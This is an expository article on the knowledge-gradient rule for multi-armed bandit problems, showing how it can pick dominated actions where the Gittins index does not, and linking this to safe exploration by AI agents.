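# Dominated Actions in Knowledge-Gradient Exploration and Their Meaning for Safe Exploration by AI Agents

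## Learning by trial: rewards, beliefs and the value of information

The knowledge gradient (KG) is a rule for choosing which action to try next when the actions' rewards are unknown. It scores each action by adding the reward the learner expects from it to the value of the single observation it would bring. Gupta and Miescke introduced the rule for picking the best of several alternatives after a round of testing, and later researchers adapted it to problems in which every test has its own payoff. *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook, 2016) proves that the adapted rule can choose an action that is worse than another available action for both reward and information.

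Suppose an agent has two ways of doing a task and has tried neither more than a few times. It expects the first to work one time in three and the second one time in four, and it has less evidence about the first, but it still tries the second.

People often have a good reason to pick what looks like the worse option. A diner who tries a new restaurant instead of an old favourite risks a worse meal to learn whether the new place is better. The agent gets no such benefit from choosing a dominated action, because the option it passes over looks better and also leaves it more to learn.

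On a website that tests banner advertisements, such a mistake loses a few clicks. But a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards, as Liaw and Plaut point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025). Nearly all the theory of sequential decisions nevertheless assumes that a learner can recover from any error. Where trials can do damage, each unnecessary one adds risk. Whether the knowledge gradient's error could lead AI agents to take such risks depends on how the error arises, and it appears even in the simplest learning problems.

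### The multi-armed bandit

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces a slot machine with several levers, or arms. Each arm pays out at its own average rate, which the gambler can discover only by pulling it. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", old slang for a slot machine. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the problem's first statement to William Thompson, a Yale biostatistician who wrote about it in 1933. It gained a reputation for being hopeless, and the mathematician Peter Whittle recalled that it drained Allied analysts during the Second World War.

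A clinical trial should identify the best treatment and also treat its own patients as well as possible. These goals conflict because identifying the best treatment requires giving some patients the others. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) describes this conflict as a tension between learning and earning.

In the formal version, the learner picks one arm at each step and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's distribution. The distributions never change. Pulling an arm alters only what the learner knows, and in the basic problem it teaches the learner nothing about the other arms. The learner wants to make the total reward as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less:

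y₀ + γy₁ + γ²y₂ + …

Here y₀ is the first reward, y₁ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and at γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends at the next step. A learner with γ = 0.9 can then expect about ten steps, and one with γ = 0.99 about a hundred.

The number of steps is the horizon. Over an infinite horizon, γ has to be below 1, or the total could grow without limit. Over a finite horizon, such as a trial with a fixed number of patients, γ can equal 1, so the last patient counts as much as the first. In both cases, the amount of future left determines how much exploring is worthwhile, and on the last pull of a finite horizon there is no reason to explore because no later choice can use what is learned.

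Edwards and colleagues call this kind of problem online and distinguish it from offline problems. An offline learner uses a limited number of trials to gather information and then makes one final decision, and only the quality of that decision counts. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) measures success by simple regret, the gap between the average payoff of the best arm and that of the arm the learner finally recommends. An online learner receives the result of every pull, good or bad, so the usual measure is cumulative regret, which sums the gaps between the best arm's average payoff and that of the arm chosen on each pull.

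Losses during the testing phase therefore don't count offline. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) defends this choice for settings where a fixed experimental period is common, and adds that a learner who tries to earn rewards at the same time may be slower to find the best policy. That seems reasonable for experiments in a simulator, but the online problem is the right model for an agent that learns while it handles real money or real patients. The error that Edwards and colleagues examine is in the online version of the knowledge gradient.

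### How a learner keeps track of an arm

Suppose every pull either succeeds, with reward 1, or fails, with reward 0. Each arm has a fixed success rate that the learner doesn't know. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each possible rate is, and revises it after every result. A Beta distribution, which is defined over the numbers from 0 to 1, is a convenient prior because updating it after a success or a failure gives another Beta distribution, so the learner only has to store two numbers per arm.

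Edwards and colleagues write the two numbers as (Σ, n), which corresponds to a Beta(Σ, n − Σ) distribution in the usual notation. Σ (sigma) counts successes and n counts observations, with the prior included as if it were a few earlier results. In the state (1, 2), for instance, all success rates are equally plausible. After a reward y, the state becomes (Σ + y, n + 1).

The ratio μ = Σ/n is the posterior mean, the average reward the learner now expects from the arm. The evidence count is n, and a smaller n means more is left to learn.

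An arm in the state (1, 3) has a posterior mean of 1/3. A success moves it to (2, 4) and raises the mean by 1/6, to 1/2. A failure moves it to (1, 4) and lowers the mean by 1/12, to 1/4. The success changes the mean more because the learner considered it less likely. In the state (100, 300), which has the same mean but a hundred times the evidence, a success raises the mean by only about 0.002.

A learner that always pulls the greedy arm, the one with the highest posterior mean, can get stuck on an inferior arm permanently. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, consider three arms with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, all starting from the state (1, 2). If the learner begins with the worst arm and succeeds twice, that arm's posterior mean is 3/4 while the others remain at 1/2. The learner keeps pulling it, and because its mean settles towards 0.7,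 which is still above 1/2, the learner may never try the two better arms.

Exploring at random is also wasteful, because it ignores how much the learner already knows about each action. In another of Russo and colleagues' examples, the learner has tried one action a thousand times with 600 successes, a second a thousand times with 400, and a third only five times with two. The second and third actions both have posterior means of roughly 0.4, but the second has almost no chance of being the best of the three, while the third has a chance of about 18% because it has been tried so few times.

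### What an observation is worth

An observation does not, on average, change an arm's expected reward. For the arm in state (1, 3), the expected reward is 1/3. After one pull it moves to 1/2 with probability 1/3 and to 1/4 with probability 2/3, and the average of those two outcomes is still 1/3. The result of the pull therefore has value as information only if it might change a later choice, which it cannot do if the learner has to stick with this arm.

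A small calculation shows how. Put beside this arm a second one that is known to succeed 40% of the time. Without further evidence the learner would always pull the known arm and expect 0.4 per pull. Suppose it tries the uncertain arm once. After a success it switches to that arm, which now has a mean of 1/2, and after a failure it returns to the known arm and its 0.4. The expected value of its best option after the trial is

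(1/3 × 1/2) + (2/3 × 2/5) = 13/30,

or about 0.433. That is a gain of 1/30 on every later pull. The trial itself costs 1/15, the difference between 2/5 and 1/3. Without discounting, two later pulls pay back the cost and a third puts the learner ahead.

Now suppose the known arm succeeds 60% of the time. After one trial, the uncertain arm's estimated success rate would be either 1/2 or 1/4. Both are below 60%, so the learner will pull the known arm next whatever the result, and the value of one observation is zero. The learner would still know more about the uncertain arm, but not enough to change its next choice.

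Economists use the same definition. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines the value of a signal in a given decision as the best expected payoff with the signal minus the best expected payoff without it. For example, someone guessing which of two equally likely possibilities is true has a 1/2 chance of being right. A signal that is correct with probability q raises that chance to q, so it is worth q − 1/2.

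A second, independent signal of the same quality doesn't improve the chance of guessing right. If it agrees with the first, the guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the two cancel out and both guesses are equally likely to be right, so switching doesn't help. A third signal can break the tie. With q = 0.7, the chance of guessing right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 after one signal, stays at 0.7 after two and rises to 0.784 after three. Someone who considered only the value of the next signal would stop after the first, even if getting the other two took almost no time or money.

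### Why learners use short cuts

The remedy in principle is to plan over everything the learner might come to believe. A standard method for this is dynamic programming, which lists every combination of arm states that could occur, works out the best action on the last pull, and then works backwards one pull at a time. If the learner has the right prior, this gives the best possible strategy.

The list is usually far too long. Villar and colleagues give a formula for the number of calculations with K arms and a planning horizon of T pulls, when rewards are successes or failures:

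(T − 1)! / [(2K)! (T − 2K − 1)!]

At T = 100, this comes to about 3.8 million for two arms, 1.1 billion for three and 4 × 10²⁰ for ten.

Small problems can be solved exactly. Earlier publications had reported two-armed problems of at most 240 pulls as feasible on an ordinary computer, but Jacko solved problems of up to about 4,440 pulls in a matter of days on a desktop machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. That is more than enough for many clinical trials with two treatments, and it gives researchers an exact standard against which to test faster methods, though it does little for problems with ten arms. In one famous special case, with independent arms and constant discounting over an infinite horizon, the Gittins index, a number computed for each arm separately, gives the optimal choice. In other cases, and often even in this one, practitioners use rules that are quick to compute and should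 come close to optimal.

A natural shortcut is to look one step ahead. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) shows how this can go wrong with a puzzle called Pandora's box. A player has an open box containing a prize of 10 and two closed boxes that each cost 1 to open. Box A holds 14 or nothing, with equal probability. Box B holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. The player may open any number of boxes but keeps only one prize.

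The 10 remains available if a box turns out to be empty, so a box can be worth opening even if its own value after its cost is below 10. That value is 6 for box A and 2.6 for box B. Opening A and then stopping is worth 11 on average, and opening B and then stopping is worth 10.6. One-step lookahead therefore selects A first.

But if the first box is empty, the player can open the other. With that option included, starting with A is worth 11.3 and starting with B is worth 11.4, so the one-step rule loses 0.1 by picking A. Scully and Terenin note that in other versions of the puzzle the loss can be arbitrarily large. The knowledge gradient also looks one step ahead, so we should expect some loss of this sort. It is more surprising that it can choose an arm that is worse for both reward and information.

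### When actions change the situation

In a bandit problem, the same arms are available after every pull. Reinforcement learning also covers problems in which an action changes the agent's situation, as when a robot moves. An action's value then includes the value of the situation it leads to, and a learner that plans exactly has to consider its uncertainty about where actions lead as well as about their rewards. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a small example in which the agent could reach 4^n distinct combinations of situation and belief in n steps, which is more than a million for ten steps. Approximations are therefore even harder to avoid than in bandits. Mistakes can also last longer, because an action may lead to a situation from which the agent cannot return. Liaw and Plaut observe that standard theory often excludes this possibility by assuming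 that the environment resets after each episode or that the agent can get from any state to any other. Safe exploration means learning by trial without causing unacceptable or irreversible harm.

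## How the knowledge gradient scores an action

The knowledge gradient began as a rule for offline problems, where only the final choice counts. In *Bayesian look ahead one-stage sampling allocations for selection of the best population* (1996), Gupta and Miescke try to find which of several normal populations has the largest mean, when the means are unknown and the populations share a known variance. They decide where to sample next by looking ahead to what the samples might show. Few people seem to have followed this up until 2008, when Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik studied the rule under its present name.

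Their rule treats each measurement as if it were the last one before the final choice. It measures the worth of an observation by the KG value, ν (nu):

ν = (expected highest posterior mean after one observation of the arm) − (highest posterior mean now)

In the earlier example, one arm is known to succeed 40% of the time and the other is in the state (1, 3). Observing the uncertain arm once raises the expected value of the best option from 2/5 to 13/30, so its KG value is 1/30. The known arm's KG value is zero because there is nothing left to learn about it.

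Offline, the rule picks the arm with the largest ν. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) lists three guarantees for this rule when measurements are normally distributed. It is optimal by definition if one measurement remains. If there are only two arms, it is optimal for any number of measurements. With more arms, it finds the best one as the number of measurements goes to infinity.

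### The online score

In 2012 Ilya Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier extended the rule to online problems, where every pull earns a reward. Powell, in *The Knowledge Gradient*, a retrospective on this research, calls the change trivial. The score of an arm becomes

μ + Hν,

where μ is the arm's posterior mean and H is the horizon multiplier, the discounted number of later decisions that can use the information. The learner pulls the arm with the highest score.

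The formula comes from pretending that the next observation is the last one the learner can learn from. The learner would pull an arm, update its beliefs once, and then keep pulling whichever arm had the highest posterior mean until the end. The first pull has expected reward μ. After the update, the highest posterior mean is on average its current value plus ν, so the later pulls have a total expected discounted reward of H times that sum. The current highest mean contributes the same amount whichever arm is pulled first, so it doesn't affect the choice, and dropping it leaves μ + Hν.

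With s pulls left, counting the present one, H is γ + γ² + … + γ^(s−1). Edwards and colleagues give the resulting formula for each kind of horizon:

| Horizon | H |
|---|---|
| Unlimited, with discounting | γ/(1 − γ) |
| s pulls left, with discounting | γ(1 − γ^(s−1))/(1 − γ) |
| s pulls left, without discounting | s − 1 |

Over an unlimited horizon, H is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. In an undiscounted trial of 100 pulls, H starts at 99 and falls by one with each pull. On the last pull H is zero, so the learner correctly pulls the greedy arm.

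The knowledge gradient scores each arm as if the present pull were the last one whose result the learner could use. With two pulls left, this is true because the second result comes too late to inform a choice, so the score ranks the arms exactly as a full calculation would. With three pulls left, the second result could inform the third choice, but the score leaves this out.

This omission can make KG understate the value of choosing an arm next, but never overstate it. The learner can always update once and then stay with one arm, so the total that KG calculates is achievable, and a learner that keeps learning can do at least as well. But KG can understate some arms by more than others, and then it may rank them in the wrong order.

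### KG exploring sensibly

Suppose a learner has two arms with yes/no rewards. Arm A is in state (6, 10), with a posterior mean of 0.6. Arm B is in state (1, 2), with a posterior mean of 0.5 and much less evidence. The horizon is unlimited and γ is 0.9, so H is 9.

If the learner pulls B, it expects a success half the time. A success would raise B's mean to 2/3, which is 1/15 better than A, and after a failure the learner would still have A. The KG value of B is therefore half of 1/15, or 1/30. Pulling A has no KG value, since even a failure would leave its mean at 6/11, about 0.545, and A would still look better than B. The scores are

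A: 0.6 + 9 × 0 = 0.6

B: 0.5 + 9 × 1/30 = 0.8

and the learner tries B.

The learner responds to B's result as a sensible person might when trying an unfamiliar option. If B succeeds, its score rises to about 0.97 while A's stays at 0.6, so the learner pulls B again. If B fails, its mean drops to 1/3. A success on the next pull would only bring it back to 0.5, still below A, so the learner returns to A.

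The learner also values exploration less when it has less time. B scores higher only if H is above 3, which requires a discount factor above 0.75 or, without discounting, at least five pulls left. With four pulls left, the scores are equal.

### The case for the rule

KG needs very little computation. With ten yes/no arms, the learner considers only twenty possible results before each pull, whereas exact planning is infeasible even over 100 pulls. For independent arms with normally distributed rewards, Ryzhov and coauthors give a formula for ν that a computer can evaluate directly.

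KG also needs no tuning. Many competing rules add an uncertainty bonus to each arm's estimated mean, and someone has to choose its size. Powell argues that this is hard to do well and that people widely overlook the problem. KG calculates its bonus from the learner's beliefs and the time left, so the same formula works for short and endless trials.

KG can also handle correlated beliefs, where observing one arm changes the learner's beliefs about others. Powell's reading list, *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, gives the example of measuring contamination. A high reading in one place makes high levels nearby more likely, so a single measurement can change many posterior means. The definition of ν already covers this because it uses the highest mean among all the arms. A 2009 paper on correlated beliefs by Frazier, Powell and Dayanik won a 2025 Test of Time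 award from INFORMS, the main American society for operations research.

The online version did well in its first tests, which Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier ran on bandit problems with normally distributed rewards, over both unlimited and finite horizons. On the unlimited problems, KG slightly outperformed the best available approximation to the Gittins index. The only other competitive rule was interval estimation, which scores each arm by the upper end of a confidence interval around its mean, and it needed careful tuning.

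These results support KG as a practical rule, but no rule can beat the exact Gittins index on average in those problems. The results also cover only one type of reward. Powell and Ryzhov later published versions of KG for yes/no rewards, counts and uniformly distributed rewards, but Edwards and colleagues note that these came without performance tests. The type of reward matters because an observation that can only be a success or a failure can have a KG value of exactly zero.

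### When one observation is worth nothing

An observation has no KG value if no possible result would change which arm looks best. Edwards and colleagues turn this into a condition that the learner can check from the most extreme rewards an arm can give. For a non-greedy arm, ν is zero if even the highest possible reward would not raise its mean above the greedy arm's. For the greedy arm, ν is zero if even the lowest possible reward would leave its mean at least as high as the next best arm's.

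With yes/no rewards, a success raises an arm's posterior mean by (1 − μ)/(n + 1). The arm's KG value is zero whenever that rise is no bigger than the gap between its mean and the greedy arm's. Since the rise shrinks as n grows, an arm's KG value can fall to zero while the arm still has a good chance of being better than the greedy arm.

Suppose a learner can choose between an uncertain arm in the state (50, 100) and an arm known to succeed 51% of the time. The uncertain arm's posterior mean is 0.5, and one more success would raise it only to 51/101, or about 0.505. Because that is still below 0.51, the arm's KG value is zero, even though there is about a 42% chance that its true success rate is above 51%. KG therefore prefers the known arm however many pulls are left, since multiplying zero by a larger H still gives zero. The learner gains no information from pulling the known arm, so it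 faces the same scores next time and never tries the uncertain arm again.

The earlier example of an arm in the state (1, 3) beside one known to succeed 60% of the time shows how much the learner can lose this way. One observation of the uncertain arm is worth nothing. Two successes in a row would raise its mean to 3/5, level with the known arm, and a third would raise it to 2/3. The table shows the learner's expected gain on each later pull if it first observes the uncertain arm a fixed number of times and then chooses between the two.

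| Observations of the uncertain arm | Expected gain per later pull |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 0.0095 |
| 10 | 0.0140 |
| Unlimited | 0.0213 |

The learner could instead try the uncertain arm up to three times, returning to the known arm at the first failure and staying with the uncertain arm only after three successes. On average, these trials yield 0.3 fewer successes than the same number of pulls of the known arm. There is a 1 in 10 chance of three successes, after which each pull of the uncertain arm yields an average of 1/15 of a success more than the known arm. Without discounting, this plan has a higher expected total than the known arm alone if there are at least 49 pulls. Over 1,000 pulls, it adds about 6.3 successes on average to the 600 expected from the known arm. KG never tries the uncertain arm, because at every horizon it scores that arm at 1/3 and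 the known arm at 0.6.

### Why the first units of information can be worthless

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the value of information, unlike that of most goods, need not show diminishing returns. A small amount of information may be too weak to change a decision, and then it has no value until more arrives. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that whether returns diminish depends partly on how one measures the amount of information. One natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout, while another, chosen adversarially, almost never does. For a learner that gathers information one pull at a time, the relevant measure is the number of observations, and the table above shows that returns can start at zero.

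Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, study the same effect in offline selection. The value of information plotted against the number of measurements is often an S-shaped curve, flat at first, then steep, then level again. A learner with many identical alternatives can therefore often do better by leaving some of them untested. Dividing the measurement budget evenly among all of them may provide too little evidence about any one to change the learner's choice, whereas using it on a few could identify a good one.

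KG can learn poorly in these problems because it counts only the value of the next measurement. Frazier and Powell propose a variant, KG(*), that calculates the average value per measurement for different numbers of measurements and uses the highest. In the example with the 60% arm, the highest average is about 0.0022 per observation, which comes from taking three observations. KG(*) therefore gives the uncertain arm a positive information value, while ordinary KG gives it zero.

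The S-curve also weakens the theoretical case for KG. Wang and Powell prove that if the value of measuring an alternative never increased as the learner gathered more evidence, KG would achieve more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best possible rule. But they also show that this condition can fail even with normally distributed measurements, because there are always cases where an observation becomes more valuable after the learner has seen others. They then look for guarantees under a weaker condition on the value of information averaged over possible results, and prove that this condition holds for problems with two alternatives.

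### Getting stuck on yes/no answers

This difficulty also arises in current applications of KG. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) addresses the offline problem of picking the best few items from a large pool, such as job applicants or language models, with a limited budget for human judgments. An evaluator either gives an item a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or says which of two items is better.

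Goldberger and Rudi started from KG because it suits small budgets and can compare different types of evaluation. They found that it often gets "stuck", as earlier researchers had also reported. A single yes/no answer carries limited information, so it can change the estimates only by a limited amount. Once the gap between the estimates for the currently selected items and the rest is large enough, no single answer can change the selection, and every possible evaluation has a KG value of zero. This can happen even when the selection is still far from certain. KG then gives no basis for choosing the next evaluation, so the learner needs another rule, such as picking one at random.

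The online version doesn't need a tie-breaking rule here, because its score still includes the posterior means. When all the KG values are zero, the learner pulls the greedy arm. This is harder to notice than a tie, but it may be worse for learning, since a random choice would at least collect some evidence about the neglected arms.

Goldberger and Rudi trace the problem to KG's assumption that the final selection comes right after the next evaluation. Before the last round, an evaluation can also be useful because it shows which items to evaluate next. Goldberger and Rudi replace KG in the early rounds with a rule that includes this benefit, and keep KG for the final rounds, where its assumption is nearly true.

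KG can still work well with yes/no answers. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) derives an exact KG formula for comparisons between two settings in Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to search for the best settings of an expensive process. The paper reports that KG often beats existing methods on benchmark problems, but also describes a case where it does badly. A likely reason for the better results is that the settings vary continuously and the model assumes that similar settings have similar values. Almost any answer then shifts the estimated best setting slightly, which gives the comparison some KG value. With a handful of separate arms, a small change in the estimates often leaves the same arm with the highest estimate.

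When observations are normally distributed, the knowledge-gradient score ν is never exactly zero. Such observations have no upper or lower limit, so there is always some chance of a result extreme enough to change which arm looks best. Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier stated that ν is always positive, but Edwards and colleagues point out that the earlier researchers had considered only normally distributed (Gaussian) rewards.

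A positive KG value can still be far too small to matter. Suppose one observation would shift an arm's posterior mean by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ, and the arm's mean is now z standard deviations below that of a known arm. Its KG value is then

ν = σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))],

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Online, KG tries the uncertain arm only if Hν is greater than the gap, zσ. For a gap of one standard deviation, H must be above about 12. For two it must be above about 236, and for four above roughly 560,000. Offline, even a tiny ν is enough to rank the arms, since measuring a worse-looking arm costs nothing extra. Online, the learner has to give up some expected reward to try the arm, so in practice it may neglect a Gaussian arm almost as completely as one with a KG value of zero.

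Some rewards have a limit on one side only, such as a waiting time, which can be very long but never less than zero. If longer is better, a non-greedy arm always has a positive KG value, because one very high reward could give it the highest estimated mean. The greedy arm can have a KG value of zero, because even the lowest possible reward may leave its estimated mean the highest. This difference can lead KG to choose a dominated action.

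## The Gittins index and why it never picks a dominated action

The Gittins index of an arm is the guaranteed payment per pull that a learner would value as much as the arm, if the learner could keep learning about the arm and drop it at any time. The British statistician John Gittins introduced it with D. M. Jones in 1974. Unlike the knowledge gradient, the index accounts for everything the learner might find out after the next pull.

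In the Pandora's box puzzle, with an open prize of 10, one-step lookahead wrongly opens box A (14 with probability 1/2) before box B (18 with probability 1/5). Scully and Terenin find the right order by giving each box an index, which is the open prize at which paying 1 to look inside would bring no expected gain:

A: 1/2 × (14 − G) = 1, so G = 12

B: 1/5 × (18 − G) = 1, so G = 13

The player should open B first because its index is higher. If B is empty, A is still worth opening because 12 is more than 10. The economist Martin Weitzman first proved that this rule is optimal for any number of boxes.

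Neither calculation uses the prize of 10. One-step lookahead, by contrast, compares each box with the current prize, so its ranking depends on that prize. It ranks A higher when the prize is below about 11.3 and B higher when it is above. A player who opens A first and finds 14 will stop, because B is no longer worth its cost, and so gives up the chance of 18.

### Comparing an arm with a sure payoff

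A learner can pull a bandit arm many times, so its index is harder to find. Suppose a casino offers a gambler a single arm, charges λ (lambda) for each pull, and lets the gambler stop for good at any time. The gambler should play for a while to see how the arm does if the charge is low, and leave at once if it is high. The Gittins index is the charge at which playing and leaving are equally good.

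Comparing the arm with a sure payoff gives the same number. If a second arm always gives a reward of λ, the learner gives up λ each time it pulls the uncertain arm, which has the same effect as a charge. In the 2012 interview *Celebrating 70*, the statistician Don Berry describes Gittins's result as turning a problem with k arms into k separate problems, each comparing one arm with a known arm.

Each of these small problems is about when to stop. Once the learner prefers the known arm, there is no reason to go back, because pulling the known arm teaches nothing and the future looks the same at every step. Let W(Σ, n) be the gambler's expected profit from an arm in state (Σ, n) under the best stopping plan. It satisfies the Bellman equation

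W(Σ, n) = max{0, μ − λ + γ[μW(Σ + 1, n + 1) + (1 − μ)W(Σ, n + 1)]}.

The zero is the profit from stopping now. Pulling the arm instead brings an expected reward of μ and costs λ. The pull succeeds with probability μ, and the gambler continues from state (Σ + 1, n + 1) if it succeeds or (Σ, n + 1) if it fails. The index is the smallest λ for which W(Σ, n) is zero.

A short horizon shows how this works. Take the arm in state (1, 3), with two pulls left and no discounting. The gambler's best plan is to pull once and to pull again only after a success, which would raise the mean to 1/2. The expected profit is

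(1/3 − λ) + 1/3 × (1/2 − λ),

which is zero at λ = 3/8. With three pulls left, the gambler could also make a third pull after two successes, when the mean would be 3/5. This adds 1/6 × (3/5 − λ) to the profit and raises the break-even charge to 2/5. With only one pull left, the break-even charge is just the mean, 1/3. The longer the gambler can keep playing, the more the right to stop is worth.

Over an unlimited horizon, a computer has to solve the equation numerically. For the same arm, the index is about 0.50 at γ = 0.9 and about 0.70 at γ = 0.99. If the alternative is an arm known to succeed 60% of the time, a learner with γ = 0.99 should therefore try the uncertain arm, which KG never tries in this case, as the previous section showed.

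### Why the arms can be scored separately

Scoring each arm alone gives the best way to play several together, though this is not obvious. In 1992, the mathematician Richard Weber published an elegant proof that uses the casino's charges.

Suppose the casino has many arms and sets the charge for each one at its current index. It never raises a charge, but if poor results push an arm's index below its charge, it lowers the charge to the new index so that the gambler is still willing to play. The gambler can then at best break even on each arm alone. Since the arms are independent, switching between them cannot produce a profit either. So under any strategy, the expected total reward is at most the expected total of the charges paid, with both discounted in the same way.

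A gambler who always pulls the arm with the highest index breaks even. Gamblers fall short only if they abandon an arm while its index is above its charge, because they have then paid for the arm's bad results and given up its good ones. A gambler who follows the highest-index rule never does this, because the rule is to keep pulling an arm until its index drops to the charge or below.

This gambler also pays the largest possible discounted total in charges. Each arm's charges never rise and depend only on that arm's own results, so always pulling the arm with the highest charge puts the largest charges first, when discounting reduces them least. The gambler's reward equals this total. Any other strategy earns at most what it pays in charges, which cannot exceed this total, so the highest-index rule is optimal.

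An arm's Gittins index depends only on that arm's state and the discount factor, whereas its KG value depends on the other arms. Two arms in the same state therefore always have the same Gittins index.

### A higher mean and less evidence

Arm 1 dominates arm 2 if

μ₁ > μ₂ and n₁ < n₂.

Arm 1 then has the higher expected reward, and the learner also has more to learn from pulling it. Pulling arm 2 while arm 1 is available is therefore a dominated action. In many pairs, though, one arm has the higher mean and the other has less evidence. The learner must then choose between earning and exploring, and either arm could be the right one.

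*Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (Yu, 2011) proves two theorems showing that the index always ranks a dominating arm higher. They cover a broad class of rewards, including yes/no results, counts and normally distributed measurements, and require the learner's beliefs to be conjugate, meaning that they keep the same mathematical form after each update, as a Beta distribution does. Gittins and You-Gan Wang had already proved the theorem about evidence for yes/no and normal rewards in 1992.

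- With the evidence count fixed, the index strictly increases with the posterior mean.
- With the posterior mean fixed, the index never increases as the evidence count grows.

The table gives some indices for yes/no arms with γ = 0.9. The learning bonus is the index minus the mean.

| State (Σ, n) | Posterior mean | Gittins index | Learning bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 0.25 | 0.380 | 0.130 |
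| (2, 4) | 0.50 | 0.635 | 0.135 |
| (3, 4) | 0.75 | 0.845 | 0.095 |
| (1, 2) | 0.50 | 0.703 | 0.203 |
| (3, 6) | 0.50 | 0.601 | 0.101 |

An arm with a higher mean has a higher expected reward on the next pull and is more likely to produce the good results that make further pulls worthwhile. The learning bonus need not rise with the mean, and in the table it is smallest for the arm with the highest mean. But it never falls by enough to cancel the gain in expected reward.

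Evidence about an arm affects its index because the learner can stop pulling it. The learner can keep pulling an arm that does well and leave one that does badly, so a rise in the arm's mean helps at least as much as an equal fall hurts. That is, the best achievable total is a convex function of the mean, so the learner benefits when the next observation can move the mean further.

Arms in the states (1, 2) and (10, 20) both have a mean of 1/2. One success would raise the first arm's mean to 2/3 but the second's only to 11/21, or about 0.524. If the alternative is a known arm that succeeds half the time, one observation of the less familiar arm raises the expected value of the best option by 1/12, compared with 1/84 for the more familiar arm. Yu's proof extends this reasoning to any number of later observations by working backwards from the last pull.

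It takes one more step to show that the index never picks a dominated arm. Write G(μ, n) for the index, and imagine a third arm with the mean of arm 1 and the evidence count of arm 2. Then

G(μ₁, n₁) ≥ G(μ₁, n₂) > G(μ₂, n₂).

The first inequality holds because arm 1 has the same mean as the imaginary arm but less evidence. The second holds because the imaginary arm has the same amount of evidence as arm 2 but a higher mean. So arm 1 has a strictly higher index than arm 2, however many other arms there are. For example, an arm in the state (1, 3) dominates one in the state (1, 4), and at γ = 0.9 their indices are 0.500 and 0.380.

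The theorem on evidence also means that when two arms have the same expected reward, the optimal rule ranks the less familiar one at least as high. This advantage can outweigh a sizeable difference in means. At γ = 0.9, an arm in the state (1, 2), with a mean of 0.5, has an index of 0.703, almost the same as the 0.707 of an arm in the state (3, 5), with a mean of 0.6. This is the right way to maximise the rewards the learner records, but it may be dangerous if unfamiliar actions can also do harm that the rewards leave out.

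### Staying with a winner

Under the stay-on-a-winner rule, if pulling an arm is optimal and the pull succeeds, then pulling it again is optimal. Berry proved this in *A Bernoulli Two-armed Bandit* (1972) for a fixed number of pulls on two independent arms that each give success or failure. In an interview, he calls it probably the most noteworthy result of a thesis on bandit problems, and says it was previously known only for one very special case with dependent arms.

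Under constant discounting over an unlimited horizon, the rule follows from the fact that a success always raises an arm's index. To see why it does, suppose the sure payoff equals the index the arm would have after a success. The learner then has no reason to pull the arm a second time, since the sure payoff would be at least as good even after a success. The first pull is therefore worth only its expected reward. That reward is less than the sure payoff, because the arm's mean is lower before a success than after it, and an index is never below the mean. The arm's current index must therefore be lower than its index after a success.

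A success raises an arm's index and doesn't affect the others, so the arm just chosen still has the highest index. A failure lowers the arm's index, but the learner doesn't always have to switch. At γ = 0.9, a failure that moves an arm into the state (1, 2) lowers its index from 0.703 to 0.500, but the arm is still a better choice than one known to succeed 40% of the time.

When rewards are not just yes or no, an arm's index rises only if the arm does better than expected. A result equal to the posterior mean leaves the mean unchanged and adds evidence, so the index cannot rise. Yu proves that there is a break-even result, at or above the mean, and that no result below it makes the arm more attractive.

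### Where the guarantee stops

The index's optimality depends on the arms being independent. If one arm's results also give information about others, pulling a dominated arm can be right, because an arm's own evidence count doesn't measure that benefit. For example, a doctor might reasonably test a drug that looks slightly worse and has been studied more if the result would help predict how well five related drugs will work.

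The definition of dominance also depends on the form of the learner's beliefs. With Beta beliefs, the next result changes the mean less when the evidence count is larger, but this isn't true of all beliefs. Suppose the learner knows that each arm's success rate is either 0.3 or 0.7 and at first considers both equally likely. One success makes the higher rate 70% likely, and so do 11 successes and 10 failures. The mean is 0.58 in both cases, and the learner has as much left to find out after 21 observations as after one.

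Constant discounting over an unlimited horizon keeps an arm's index from changing while the learner pulls another arm. With a fixed number of pulls, pulling other arms reduces what an arm is worth. In the earlier example, the arm in state (1, 3) has a break-even charge of 2/5 with three pulls left, but only 3/8 after the learner uses one pull on another arm. The casino's charges for that arm then no longer depend only on the arm's own results, so Weber's proof fails. Break-even charges still rise with the mean and do not rise with evidence, but always choosing the arm with the highest charge may no longer be optimal.

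Berry conjectured in 1972 that the optimal strategy would still avoid dominated arms when there are two independent yes/no arms with the same kind of prior and a fixed number of equally weighted pulls. If one arm's mean is at least as high as the other's, and the learner has no more evidence about it than about the other, then pulling it first should be optimal.

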